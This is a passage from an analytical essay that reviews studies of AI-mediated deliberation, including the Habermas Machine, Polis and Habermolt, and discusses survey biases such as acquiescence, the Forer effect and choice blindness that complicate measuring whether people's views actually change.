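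The experiment with human mediators helps a little here, since it had no critique phase either. Tessler and colleagues looked at the rounds in which the human's statement beat the machine's and found a similar convergence of views. This suggests that groups can converge without critiques and that the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to the AI. The analysis was exploratory, meaning it searched the data for patterns instead of testing a prediction made in advance. *Habermas Machine* also reports that the machine and the human mediators raised group agreement by about the same amount. However, participants read both statements, so the machine's could have influenced them even when they preferred the human's.

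The opinion exposure cohort's results leave open whether people can converge without a mediator, because its members read and rated each other's paragraphs but didn't hold a conversation. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people talked in text chats of three, with no AI-written statement. Among the control groups, the distance between the two members who were furthest apart shrank by 0.37 points on the seven-point scale. Participants in those groups shifted by an average of 0.24 points in either direction after the video, and by 0.70 points during the chat. The countries, questions and measures differ, so this doesn't contradict the DeepMind finding, but it suggests that the useful contrast may be between reading opinions and responding to them, with or without an AI system.

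### Did liking the statement make people move?

Tessler and colleagues also found that the more strongly a participant endorsed the final group statement, the more closely that person's final position rating followed the ratings the other members had given before the discussion. This held after the researchers accounted for the participant's own initial rating. They suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift.

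That may be right, but the same correlation would appear if changes in position led people to endorse the statement. Joan might have changed her mind on reading an early draft, then endorsed the final statement because it matched her new view. She would have changed her mind before endorsing the statement, even though she gave her final position rating afterwards.

A third factor could also explain both the endorsements and the shift in positions. People who are open to other views, or just agreeable, may be more inclined to endorse a group text and to move towards the group. If nobody feels strongly about a question, it may also be easier to write a statement that everyone likes, and easier for people to change their positions. To show that the statement caused the shift, researchers would have to randomly assign groups statements of different quality and see whether groups with better ones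 moved further.

Even if the researchers are right that a well-liked statement helps people change their positions, most people who endorsed a statement may not have changed theirs. The correlation concerns differences between strong and weak endorsers, and it could arise from a minority who were persuaded, while many others liked the text and kept their positions.

### What participants reported about themselves

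At the end of each round, participants answered a short survey about whether the process had affected their view. In 60.3% of cases they reported no change. In 30.1% they said their view had moved "closer to the group opinion", and in 4.6% that it had moved in some other way. When asked which text best expressed their current perspective, they chose the final group statement in 66.6% of cases and their own original opinion in 33.3%.

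These answers overlap in an interesting way. If "no change" accounts for 60.3% of cases, then all the other cases together make up 39.7%. Even if every one of those participants had preferred the group's text, they could supply only 39.7 of the 66.6 percentage points. The remaining 26.9 must come from participants who reported no change:

> 60.3% + 66.6% − 100% = 26.9%

So in at least 26.9% of cases, someone said that their view had not changed and that the group's text expressed it better than their own text did. These cases would make up at least two-fifths of all choices in favour of the group's text. The calculation assumes that both percentages refer to the same set of answers. The shares for the three answers about change add up to only 95%, so there may be a small mismatch, but it is hardly large enough to remove the overlap.

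The natural explanation is that the group statement articulated participants' views better than they had themselves, as in Ruth's case. Participants had only five minutes to write their own view. The machine-written statement was also about twice as long as the average opinion, at least in the comparison with human mediators, so it had room for points that a participant agreed with but had left out. Someone may also report "no change" because they are still on the same side, even though they now accept an exception they used to reject. And since participants could choose only between the two texts, preferring the group's doesn't mean that it fitted their view exactly.

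Researchers could replace this lower bound with an exact figure by counting the people who gave both answers in the DeepMind team's published data. A third-party description, *Habermas Machine Dataset*, lists the position ratings and the end-of-round survey responses among the files, so researchers could also check whether people who reported no change had kept the same position rating.

Such a check would be worthwhile because people are bad at reporting how their own views have changed. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) discuss a 2017 poll about Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate in Alabama who faced allegations of sexual misconduct against underage women. In the poll, 29% of voters said the allegations made them more likely to support Moore. Presumably few of them liked him more because of the allegations, and Graham and Coppock argue that many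 were using the question to say that they supported him anyway. When they let people state their level of support first, people exaggerated the change substantially less. *Errata*, their later list of corrections, leaves the argument intact and notes that answers to such questions are often wrong even about the direction of an effect.

In the DeepMind survey, a participant who liked the group's statement might similarly have ticked "closer to the group opinion" to say that they were close to it, which would make the 30.1% too high. Participants had already had a chance to rate the statements, so they may have been less likely to do this. The figure could also be too low, because people tend to remember their past attitudes as more like their present ones than they were. Joan could sincerely report no change even if she had disagreed an hour earlier with what she now believes.

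In the self-reports, 30.1% of answers indicated movement, while the index suggests a net crossing by about one participant in 25. Both figures could be accurate, because most of those who moved closer to the group may have stayed on the same side of the claim, and people who crossed in opposite directions will have partly cancelled out in the index. Tessler and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2024 paper that participants "often updated their views after the deliberation". The more cautious description in their 2026 paper, that "some amount of belief change occurred", fits the numbers better.

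### The pull of the majority

In 803 of the 1,047 discussions (about 77%), the members did not all start on the same side. Tessler and colleagues used these discussions to see which side gained. Depending on the cohort, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the initial minority in 20 to 26%. The full ratings also moved towards the majority's side. In the first cohort, the odds of a rating more favourable to the majority were about 1.7 times as high after the session as before.

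Random answers are unlikely to have caused this drift. In a group that starts four against one, four people can leave the majority by mistake and only one can join it, so errors should shrink the majority on average. A real influence must have outweighed this effect. It could be that the majority had more people to think of good arguments, or that people were reluctant to stand apart, but the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

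Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine produced this drift by showing people a series of texts that favoured the majority. They used embeddings to place each text on a line between a sentence rejecting the claim and a sentence affirming it, then counted how many of the statements a group saw fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. Groups that saw more such statements did not move reliably further towards the majority. The researchers conclude that any shift came from the statements' content and not from mere exposure to the majority's view.

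The test can't support a conclusion this strong. The place of a participant's written opinion on the line correlated at 0.64 with that person's initial position rating, which is respectable but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. A measure that imprecise can easily miss a modest effect. It also counts only which side of the median a statement falls on, so two statements that count the same could differ in how persuasively they argue for the majority's view.

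### The citizens' assembly

The virtual citizens' assembly allowed a test that the main cohorts did not, because all its groups discussed the same nine questions. The researchers could therefore see whether separate groups, each with its own statements, tended to move in the same direction. The group agreement index rose as it had in the other cohorts. In exploratory analyses, Tessler and colleagues also found some evidence of a common shift on five of the nine questions:

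| Claim | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| The UK should try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| It should be easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| The UK should encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| The UK should raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| The UK should reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Testing nine questions gives a fair chance of at least one "significant" result by luck, and only the prisons and asylum results would clearly remain significant after a strict correction for this. Members did not move at all on Brexit. On free childcare from birth, opposition grew from 33% to 41%, but the change in the ratings was too small to rule out chance.

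The asylum result is perhaps the most interesting, because the pull of the majority doesn't readily explain it. Fewer than half of the members initially wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, yet agreement rose by 12 points. The same reasoning applies to national pride. The majority's pull alone could explain the shift on prisons, since 60% already agreed with the claim and most groups would have started with a majority in favour. The same is true of the minimum wage and net zero. On asylum and national pride, something in the statements or the process seems to have moved people, unless many of them had started out neutral.

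Political bias in the language model is one possible explanation for the shifts. Most of the five went in a direction usually associated with the left, though the one on national pride did not. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side of their median opinion also moved more towards agreeing, and found no reliable relationship. The estimate was slightly positive, and its margin of error included both zero and an effect twice the estimate, so the test could have missed some bias. It would also miss a slant in the machine's choice of arguments if the text's overall position stayed near the middle.

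All five shifts were also towards agreeing with the printed claim. If people become more likely to tick "agree" when they are tired, that could explain part of the movement, but not the results on Brexit or childcare. A comparison group would have shown whether tiredness had this effect, but the assembly had none because every member took part in the mediated discussions.

How strongly these analyses count as evidence depends partly on whether they were planned in advance. Tessler and colleagues say that they preregistered, or publicly recorded beforehand, the primary analyses for all seven of their evaluation experiments. Their reference list gives five registrations, of which three have titles about comparing versions of the model, one about the human mediators and one about excluding critiques. A registration can cover more than its title suggests, but the researchers describe both the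 shifts on particular questions in the assembly and the comparison with successful human mediators as exploratory. Both results are worth testing in another study designed for that purpose.

### After the session

Tessler and colleagues collected the last position ratings at the end of the session and report no later follow-up. They could perhaps have added one to the assembly with little extra effort, by asking members each week about the previous week's questions. Without a follow-up, the study can't show whether anyone's view stayed stable after they left the room, which is the third part of the definition of agreement.

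A change in participants' answers may not mean that their positions moved. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* followed responses to 183 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and behaviour in the United States, between 2006 and 2014. Most of the changes in people's answers looked like short-term shifts or measurement error. Those people hadn't spent an hour discussing the questions, so a deliberation might produce more lasting change.

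Two papers by other researchers used the public data, but neither reanalysed the changes in position. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) compared participants' ratings of the Habermas Machine's statements with the statements' ambiguity. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) used 174 five-person groups from the citizens' assembly to study how a platform should choose which opinions to display. No independent team appears to have repeated the before-and-after comparison with the machine, so the estimates of how far people moved still rest on the original 2023 sessions.

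## What do other AI consensus systems measure?

Most other AI consensus systems measure how many people support a text. They rarely measure what those people thought about the underlying question before and after the process. The systems differ in whose support they count and in how much of the text a machine wrote.

### Finding a shared sentence or writing one

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, distinguish AI that "discovers" consensus among positions people have written from AI that "generates" consensus statements. They prefer discovery because showing people that others share their view corrects a mistake about what others think, and doesn't require persuading anybody. A system that writes the consensus may take over work that the participants should be doing.

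Discovery would work best in a group of people like Ruth, who already agree but each suppose that hardly anyone else shares their view.

But a vote for a sentence can mean different things, whoever wrote it. People who vote for another participant's sentence are still responding to words they didn't choose. They may believe it, tolerate it or just want to finish the list, as they might with a paragraph written by an AI.

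### Support from every side

Polis is the best-known system for finding statements that a group can agree on. It is an open-source platform where participants submit short statements about a policy question and vote on one another's. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) reports that Taiwan and Australia have used it for national policymaking. Polis limits how much each user can contribute and doesn't allow direct replies, which tend to turn into quarrels. Its software sorts participants into clusters by how they vote, then looks for statements that get support in every cluster.

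Polis measures a form of *bridging*, which means winning support from groups that usually disagree. It counts a statement as common ground if people who vote differently on most things vote the same way on this one. A statement supported by 65% of one group and 60% of another would rank above one supported by 90% and 20%. Participants don't answer a fixed question before and after deliberating, so Polis can't show whether anyone's view changed.

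Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, doubt that a Polis vote shows what people value. Their examples come from an exercise in which members of the public proposed principles for a chatbot. Comments that the AI should be fun and that it should not give advice found broad support. Klingefjord and colleagues ask whether someone who votes for such a comment must hold a particular value, and whether other supporters hold the same one.

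Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, applied bridging in a much harder setting. From April to July 2024, during the war that followed the attack of 7 October 2023, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders. They held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, with about 100 people in all. A joint dialogue with about 120 people followed. Each dialogue had four steps:

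1. Participants anonymously answered open questions on Remesh, a platform for large online dialogues, and voted on a sample of one another's answers. An algorithm predicted the votes they had not cast.
2. The researchers picked out the answers that seemed to have support on all sides.
3. A GPT-4 model extracted the separate ideas and wrote a clear version of each, keeping participants' words where it could. Language experts and representatives of the sides reviewed the results.
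4. All participants voted on the finished statements, this time without any predicted votes.

The process therefore finds consensus and then writes it up, which puts it on both sides of the line that Enríquez and colleagues draw.

For the second step, the researchers used two measures. The simpler one gives each statement the level of support it has in its least supportive group:

> a_min(*s*) = the smallest value of a(*s*, *G*) across all groups *G*

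Here a(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*. A statement with 95%, 94% and 60% support from three groups scores 60%, regardless of the third group's size.

The researchers borrowed the other measure from Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X that adds context to posts. It models the vote of person *p* on statement *s* as a sum:

> vote ≈ μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s

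The first term is the general tendency to agree, i_p is this person's own tendency to agree with anything, and the product f_p · f_s captures whether the person and the statement lean the same way politically. The remaining term, i_s, is the statement's appeal across the political divide. The personal term partly corrects for acquiescence. If a statement happened to reach many people like Owen, who agree with most things, the model would attribute some of their agreement to i_p instead of i_s. It can't correct for someone who is usually critical but agrees with one particular statement out of politeness.

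In the final vote of the joint dialogue, five demands to world leaders each had the support of at least 90% of participants in all three groups. Participants ranked the demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages highest. Among five further statements addressed to people in the region, support was lowest for ending the occupation and settlement expansion (84% in the least supportive group) and highest for both peoples' right to self-determination (96%).

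The participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and Konya and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general. They call the project a case study, not research, and report no measure of anyone's position before and after, so it is unclear whether the dialogues changed any minds or only revealed what the peacebuilders already had in common. The immediate aim was practical, since the five demands went into a joint letter for use in advocacy.

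The Israeli Jewish participants had named "the justification for the attack on October 7" as something they would not accept from the other side. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the results, some worried that this would rule out any discussion of why the attack happened. They agreed to distinguish justifying the attack, which means calling it morally right, from explaining its causes. Before they made this distinction, people could have voted for the same sentence while disagreeing about what it prohibited, and the percentage in favor would not have shown that disagreement.

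### A statement for every group, or a veto

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write a slate, or short list, of statements that may contradict one another, rather than a single text that everyone must support. In a pilot, they condensed the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion policy into five statements.

With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people with similar enough views deserve a statement of their own. The process assigns 20 people to each statement. The slate fails if there is another possible statement that 20 or more people would all rate at or above some level, such as 5, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level. A slate with no such failure has *balanced justified representation*. Fish and colleagues prove that their process achieves this if the language model always predicts correctly how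 much a person would like a statement and always writes the best statement for a given set of people.

Boehmer and colleagues illustrate what "balanced" means with an example of nine people who hold a view and one who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each view would represent everybody, but it would suggest an even split. A balanced slate gives nine-tenths of the space to the majority's view.

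Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, described generative social choice as the only method so far with provable guarantees of representation. It guarantees that people can find their views somewhere on a slate of statements, so a population that disagrees bitterly about abortion could still get a perfect slate. The method needs people's opinions only once, so it also doesn't measure whether they change.

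Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, think a single statement can come with a guarantee for minorities. They object that the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, lets a slim majority override everyone else, and that nobody has properly defined what it means for a voting rule to find common ground. They propose a test that a statement passes if no coalition of voters can block it. A coalition of 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the alternatives to it. Larger coalitions need fewer alternatives.

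In the earlier example with three prison drafts, Joan and Ruth are 40% of the group, so they can block a draft if they both prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it. They prefer A and C to B, and two drafts out of three is 67%, so they block B. Martin and Leila block A in the same way. Nobody can block the moderate draft C, because no one prefers more than one draft to it, so C wins again. The veto test also uses only rankings, so C would win even if four of the five people somewhat disagreed with it. Chooi and colleagues tested their method on preferences that ChatGPT had simulated, so it is unknown how real groups would react to the winners.

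### Asking whether the result is fair

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to measure something more specific than support for a comment. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and had each talk to a GPT-4 chatbot about how an AI model should respond to a difficult request. In one of the three scenarios, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.

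The chatbot asked participants what they would pay attention to in such a situation and turned their answers into "values cards". One criterion from these interviews was whether the adviser could help the person find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. GPT-4 then wrote short stories about someone who moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants judged whether the character had become wiser. The researchers linked the two values if a majority said yes. This produced a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 links.

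Agreement here means that most people who read a story consider one value wiser than another in a particular context. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and asked whether its position was fair. 89% said it was.

This question comes close to measuring ratification separately, which other systems don't attempt. It would have let Leila say that she got a fair hearing without saying that she agreed. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude from the answers that participants "retroactively endorsed" the values that others had judged wiser than theirs. That doesn't follow, because people can think an election was fair and still think the wrong candidate won.

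The study did not measure participants' beliefs before the process. In follow-up questions, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. Even a before-and-after measure would have needed careful interpretation, because people who come to agree on how a chatbot should talk to a frightened girl may still disagree as much as ever about whether abortion is wrong. GPT-4 also wrote the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people.

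### When a model does the endorsing

Some researchers don't ask people to endorse the final text. Boehmer and colleagues used a newer version of generative social choice to write slates of statements from online drug reviews and from comments in a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The reviewers and residents never rated the slates. GPT-4o predicted their ratings from what they had written, and the new system did better than four alternatives on these predicted ratings. To make the evaluation more independent, the researchers used a different prompting method from the one used to choose the statements. The two methods' predictions correlated only weakly, so at least one must be a poor guide to how people would have rated the statements.

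In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) used predicted support as a teaching tool. They had 44 students draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring, and showed them predictions of how 90 people interviewed by an AI system would respond. The predictions matched the interviewees' own positions on the two original proposals 82% of the time, but the interviewees' support for the students' reworded policies was only predicted. The students filled in a survey afterwards but not before.

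Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion in the user's name, propose group statements and rank the other agents' proposals. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from the rankings. Users can inspect, edit or withdraw what their agent has done, so their only part in the deliberation may be approving its work.

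Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agents, or may never have looked. A revision doesn't show whether the agent had misrepresented the user or the user had changed their mind, so changes in belief can't be separated from corrections of errors.

The agents may need correcting. Opinions they wrote without a fresh interview were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own leanings made the opinions more alike, but they haven't isolated the cause.

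They also had two language models judge how well statements written by different methods represented the agents. One judge chose a statement written with instructions to be specific over a plain summary in 26% of the clear-cut comparisons, and the other chose it in 87%. Two models that disagree this much about which text represents someone are a weak substitute for asking the person.

### Two experiments that tracked attitudes

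Two randomised experiments did ask people for their positions before and after a conversation, though neither gave them a group statement to endorse.

For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 people in the United States in October 2022 to chat about gun regulation. They paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or already too strict. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested rewordings to one partner before they sent a message. The rewordings were more polite, restated the other person's point, or acknowledged that holding a different view was legitimate. People accepted two-thirds of the suggestions.

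People whose partners had the assistant rated the quality of their conversations about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect and listen to their opponents. Views on gun policy shifted slightly on average, but no more with the assistant than without it. The researchers found no sign that the benefits had lasted when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

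The assistant was designed to leave the content of messages unchanged, and Argyle and colleagues had predicted that it wouldn't affect policy views. The result still shows that people can feel better understood without moving closer on the issue. A group statement that addresses everyone's complaints may well give its readers the same feeling.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations between partisans and an AI system. The conversations made participants less hostile to the other party when the AI defied their expectations of how a partisan thinks, but did not change their attitudes on the issues.

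The other experiment, Li and colleagues' study of AI-guided reflection, had 391 groups. Before a group chat, participants spent seven minutes watching a video, writing down their thoughts in response to set questions, or talking to a chatbot that asked about their reasoning and was instructed to stay neutral. The participants who watched the video were the control, which provided the baseline for random changes of answer. Everyone stated their position on a policy at the start, after the seven minutes, and after the group chat.

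During the seven minutes, 30.1% of those who talked to the chatbot changed their answer, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote and 17.4% of the control group, who watched a video. The video group moved more during the group chat, and by the third measurement the average shift was about the same in all three conditions (0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with writing and 0.79 with the video). The chatbot seems to have made changes happen sooner without adding to them. Without the third measurement, the study would have concluded that the chatbot changed more minds.

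Positions within groups also converged during the chat in every condition. The distance between the two members who were furthest apart shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues suggest that reflecting with the AI prepared people to reach a deeper consensus. That is possible, but these figures start from the second measurement, when the conditions had already begun to differ, so they don't show which groups ended up closest together. Measuring from the first answers would have had a different problem. The researchers had used those answers to put opponents in the same group where they could, so part of any narrowing would have been regression to the mean.

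| System or study | What counts as agreement | Belief measured before and after? |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Ratings of an AI-written statement, and votes for it | Yes, with position ratings |
| Polis | Votes for participants' own statements across clusters | No |
| Konya and colleagues | Share agreeing in the least supportive group | None reported |
| Generative social choice | Every large enough like-minded group has a statement it rates well | No |
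| Moral graph | Majority judgments that one value is wiser than another | No, only follow-up questions |
| Habermolt | AI agents' rankings of statements | No |
| Argyle and colleagues | No group statement | Yes, views on gun policy |
| Li and colleagues | Smaller distance between group members' positions | Yes, at three points |

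## Why might people endorse a statement they do not believe?

Nearly all of these systems depend on people reporting whether they agree with something, and these reports can differ from what people think. Some people agree with almost anything, and others make up an opinion when asked for one. People also tend to recognise themselves in a text that would fit anybody, and they may defend an answer they never gave if told it is theirs. They may also agree because they want to help the researchers. These mechanisms vary a good deal in strength, and the 2024 experiments with the Habermas Machine guard against some of them better than others.

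### Agreeing by default

Owen endorses the prison paragraph because of acquiescence, an old problem in survey research. People answer "agree", "true" or "yes" more often than "disagree", "false" or "no", whatever the question. Agreeing takes less effort than looking for an objection. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* notes that the agree/disagree format can inflate endorsement and that political scientists often overlook the problem.

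Researchers can measure acquiescence bias by writing a claim in two opposite versions and randomly assigning people to see one of them. Some people judge "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and others judge "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump". Without acquiescence, the share who accept the first version should equal the share who reject the second. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalysed a 2020 US experiment of this kind, in which the two shares differed by 14.7 percentage points on average. When they reran it, the gap was 11.7 points on the original survey platform and 4.9 points on a panel with more careful respondents.

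The gap counts the bias twice, because people lean towards "agree" on both versions. If they lean equally each time, a single wording inflates apparent belief by about half the gap, which is 6 or 7 points on the weaker platform and 2 or 3 on the better one. Oddly, people on the weaker platform who claimed a postgraduate degree acquiesced the most. Cruz and colleagues blame inattentive and dishonest respondents for this pattern, which disappeared on the better panel. On the weaker platform it persisted even among people who had passed every attention check, so such checks don't solve the problem.

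The DeepMind researchers had no reversed versions of their group statements, which would probably have been hard to write because a compromise has no obvious opposite. However, Tessler and colleagues report that endorsement was similarly high in the citizens' assembly, whose members did not come from the crowdsourcing platform that supplied most other participants. If most of the agreement had come from careless crowd workers, endorsement should have been lower in the assembly. Acquiescence probably raises the ratings somewhat, but an effect of a few points can't explain most of the endorsement.

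### Opinions made up on the spot

People can also answer sincerely without having had an opinion before being asked. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that this was common. He studied interviews that asked the same people the same questions several times over four years. On some questions, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a minority held stable views on these questions and that many of the others were answering more or less at random.

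John Zaller gave a more charitable account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He thought that most people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind first. On this view, Owen might favour fewer prisoners just after reading about reoffending, and more just after hearing about a burglary on his street. Both answers would be sincere, but neither would help us much in predicting his answer next week.

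*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments at Lund University in Sweden. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, then rated it again a few minutes later. Between the two ratings, the researchers secretly altered some of the answers, for reasons explained below. Among the unaltered answers, 11% had crossed the midpoint by the second rating in one experiment and 13% in the other. A week later the figures were 12% and 17%. Most of the instability had therefore appeared within minutes, much as Converse's argument would predict.

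A group statement can easily persuade someone in this state, because it supplies the considerations as well as the conclusion. The DeepMind procedure offered some protection, since participants spent five minutes writing their own opinion before they saw any statement. This may have helped people work out what they thought, but it may also have led some to invent a view. The seven-point scale included "neutral" but not "don't know", a common omission. *Measurement Gap* cites an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered "don't know" or "not sure". Leaving out these options encourages people to guess on questions of fact.

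### Descriptions that fit everybody

In 1948 the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test and later handed each of them a written sketch of their character. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 on average. Forer had given all of them the same sketch, compiled largely from an astrology book. One typical remark was that the reader had a good deal of unused ability. The tendency to accept a general and mostly flattering description as an accurate account of oneself is called the *Forer effect*.

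A group statement resembles Forer's sketch in that several people with different views read the same text, and each knows that their own words went into it. Ruth and Leila would probably both think a sentence about balancing public safety with the chance of a fresh start was close to what they had written. The sentence is also mildly flattering, because it presents the group as reasonable people who have considered both sides. The next section covers whether vague wording accounts for much of the agreement.

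The best evidence against a pure Forer effect comes from a DeepMind study of the Habermas Machine's forerunner. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less on a seven-point scale. Their agreement therefore depended partly on whether the statement drew on their own opinions, whereas Forer never used his students' tests. Tessler and colleagues' critique-exclusion experiment points the same way. But the drop was small, and statements written without a person's opinion still won most of that person's agreement. Some of this remaining agreement must be due to overlap between members' views, and some may be the Forer effect.

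### Defending an answer one never gave

*Choice blindness* is a failure to notice that an outcome differs from what one chose. In the original experiment, as Strandberg and colleagues describe it, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes presented the other face as their choice. Many participants accepted that face as their choice and explained why they had preferred it.

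Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried something similar with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They approached people walking through a park, and 160 agreed to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, for example on whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The rest rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

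The clipboard was rigged to change some of the statements after participants had responded to them. These statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, revealing the same statements with their meaning reversed. The participants' marks stayed where they were, so someone who had strongly agreed that mass surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

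The experimenter then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three had been reversed. After each answer, the experimenter restated the position ("so you do agree that" surveillance ought to be permitted), which gave participants who had misread the sentence a second chance to notice. Participants corrected a little under half of the reversed answers, counting those they claimed only in the debriefing to have found odd, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three independent raters judged transcripts of the explanations. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that the person had clearly argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

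The reversals that people missed were large, moving a participant's apparent position by 4.4 points on average, about half the length of the scale. People noticed reversals more often when they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions in general as strong were no better at noticing.

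Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the participants had no real opinions, because that would mean half of the Swedish population had no articulated attitude to the most prominent moral issues of the day. Zaller's account suggests a less drastic explanation. People who want to forbid mass surveillance usually know the case for it too, and they can draw on that case once they believe they supported it. Their original answer may have been a fair summary of what they thought at the time, but they evidently did not hold it firmly enough to notice that it had been reversed.

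### Could this happen with a group statement?

The Habermas Machine study did not trick participants in this way. They knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and nobody told them that a statement was their own earlier answer. Everyone also had to write a critique of the winning first draft, which gave them a chance to object, whereas participants in the park had to interrupt a conversation to correct an answer. So the 2024 design protects fairly well against people endorsing the opposite of their view, and it would be surprising if Ruth endorsed a paragraph in favour of building more prisons.

 

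Smaller differences from a person's own view are easier to miss. Suppose Ruth wrote that the courts should stop jailing people for petty offences, and the statement proposes that they "make more use of community sentences". She may read this as her own view, better worded, although it commits the courts to much less. In over a quarter of cases, participants reported no change of view but preferred the group's text to their own. They may have found it better worded, but people who had adopted a slightly different position without noticing would have given the same answers.

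### When accepting an answer changes the attitude

Hall and colleagues debriefed their participants straight away, so they couldn't tell whether the reversed opinions would have lasted. Strandberg and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. Participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet, then went over four of their answers with the experimenter. The software had moved two of these to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read out and confirm each answer, while the other half also had to explain it. Everyone rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

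Participants again accepted about half of the false answers. Of the answers they accepted, 73% in the first experiment and 67% in the second were on the false side of the midpoint a few minutes later. After a week, 41% and 47% still were, compared with 12% and 17% of the answers the researchers had not changed.

These percentages exaggerate the effect somewhat, because participants tended to accept false answers where they had been less confident from the start, and weakly held opinions may drift more anyway. A safer comparison uses all the altered answers, including those that participants corrected, because the software picked at random which answers to alter. By this measure, the tampering moved attitudes by 12 or 13 points on the 100-point line within minutes. A week later, about 5 points of the shift remained in the first experiment and 7 in the second, though some participants may have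 remembered their second rating and repeated it. The effect is modest, but it came from a few seconds of false information and no argument from anyone else.

Strandberg and colleagues also report that explaining an accepted answer made the shift about 10 points larger, but the evidence for this is weaker. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the altered ones, so those who still accepted them may have had especially weak views. Across all the altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points, which could be due to chance. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer also did not reliably shift further.

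The experiments suggest that ratifying a statement could itself lead people to believe it. Leila endorses the prison paragraph because the process was fair, not because she wants fewer prisoners. Later she remembers that she agreed with it, and when her sister asks why, she comes up with some reasons. A week later she may give the claim about reducing the prison population a higher rating than she did before the session. If her new view is stable, she meets the working definition of agreement, which doesn't depend on how people came to their views. Many people would still think less of such an agreement than of one reached because the arguments were good.

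This may also explain why, in Tessler and colleagues' study, people who endorsed the final statement more strongly moved further towards the group. Endorsing the statement may itself have moved them, regardless of its content. But Leila's case is only loosely comparable to the Lund experiments, because participants there believed they had already held the view, while Leila knows she is endorsing a group's text. She also had to write a critique, which would have reminded her of what she disliked about the text.

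### Telling researchers what they want to hear

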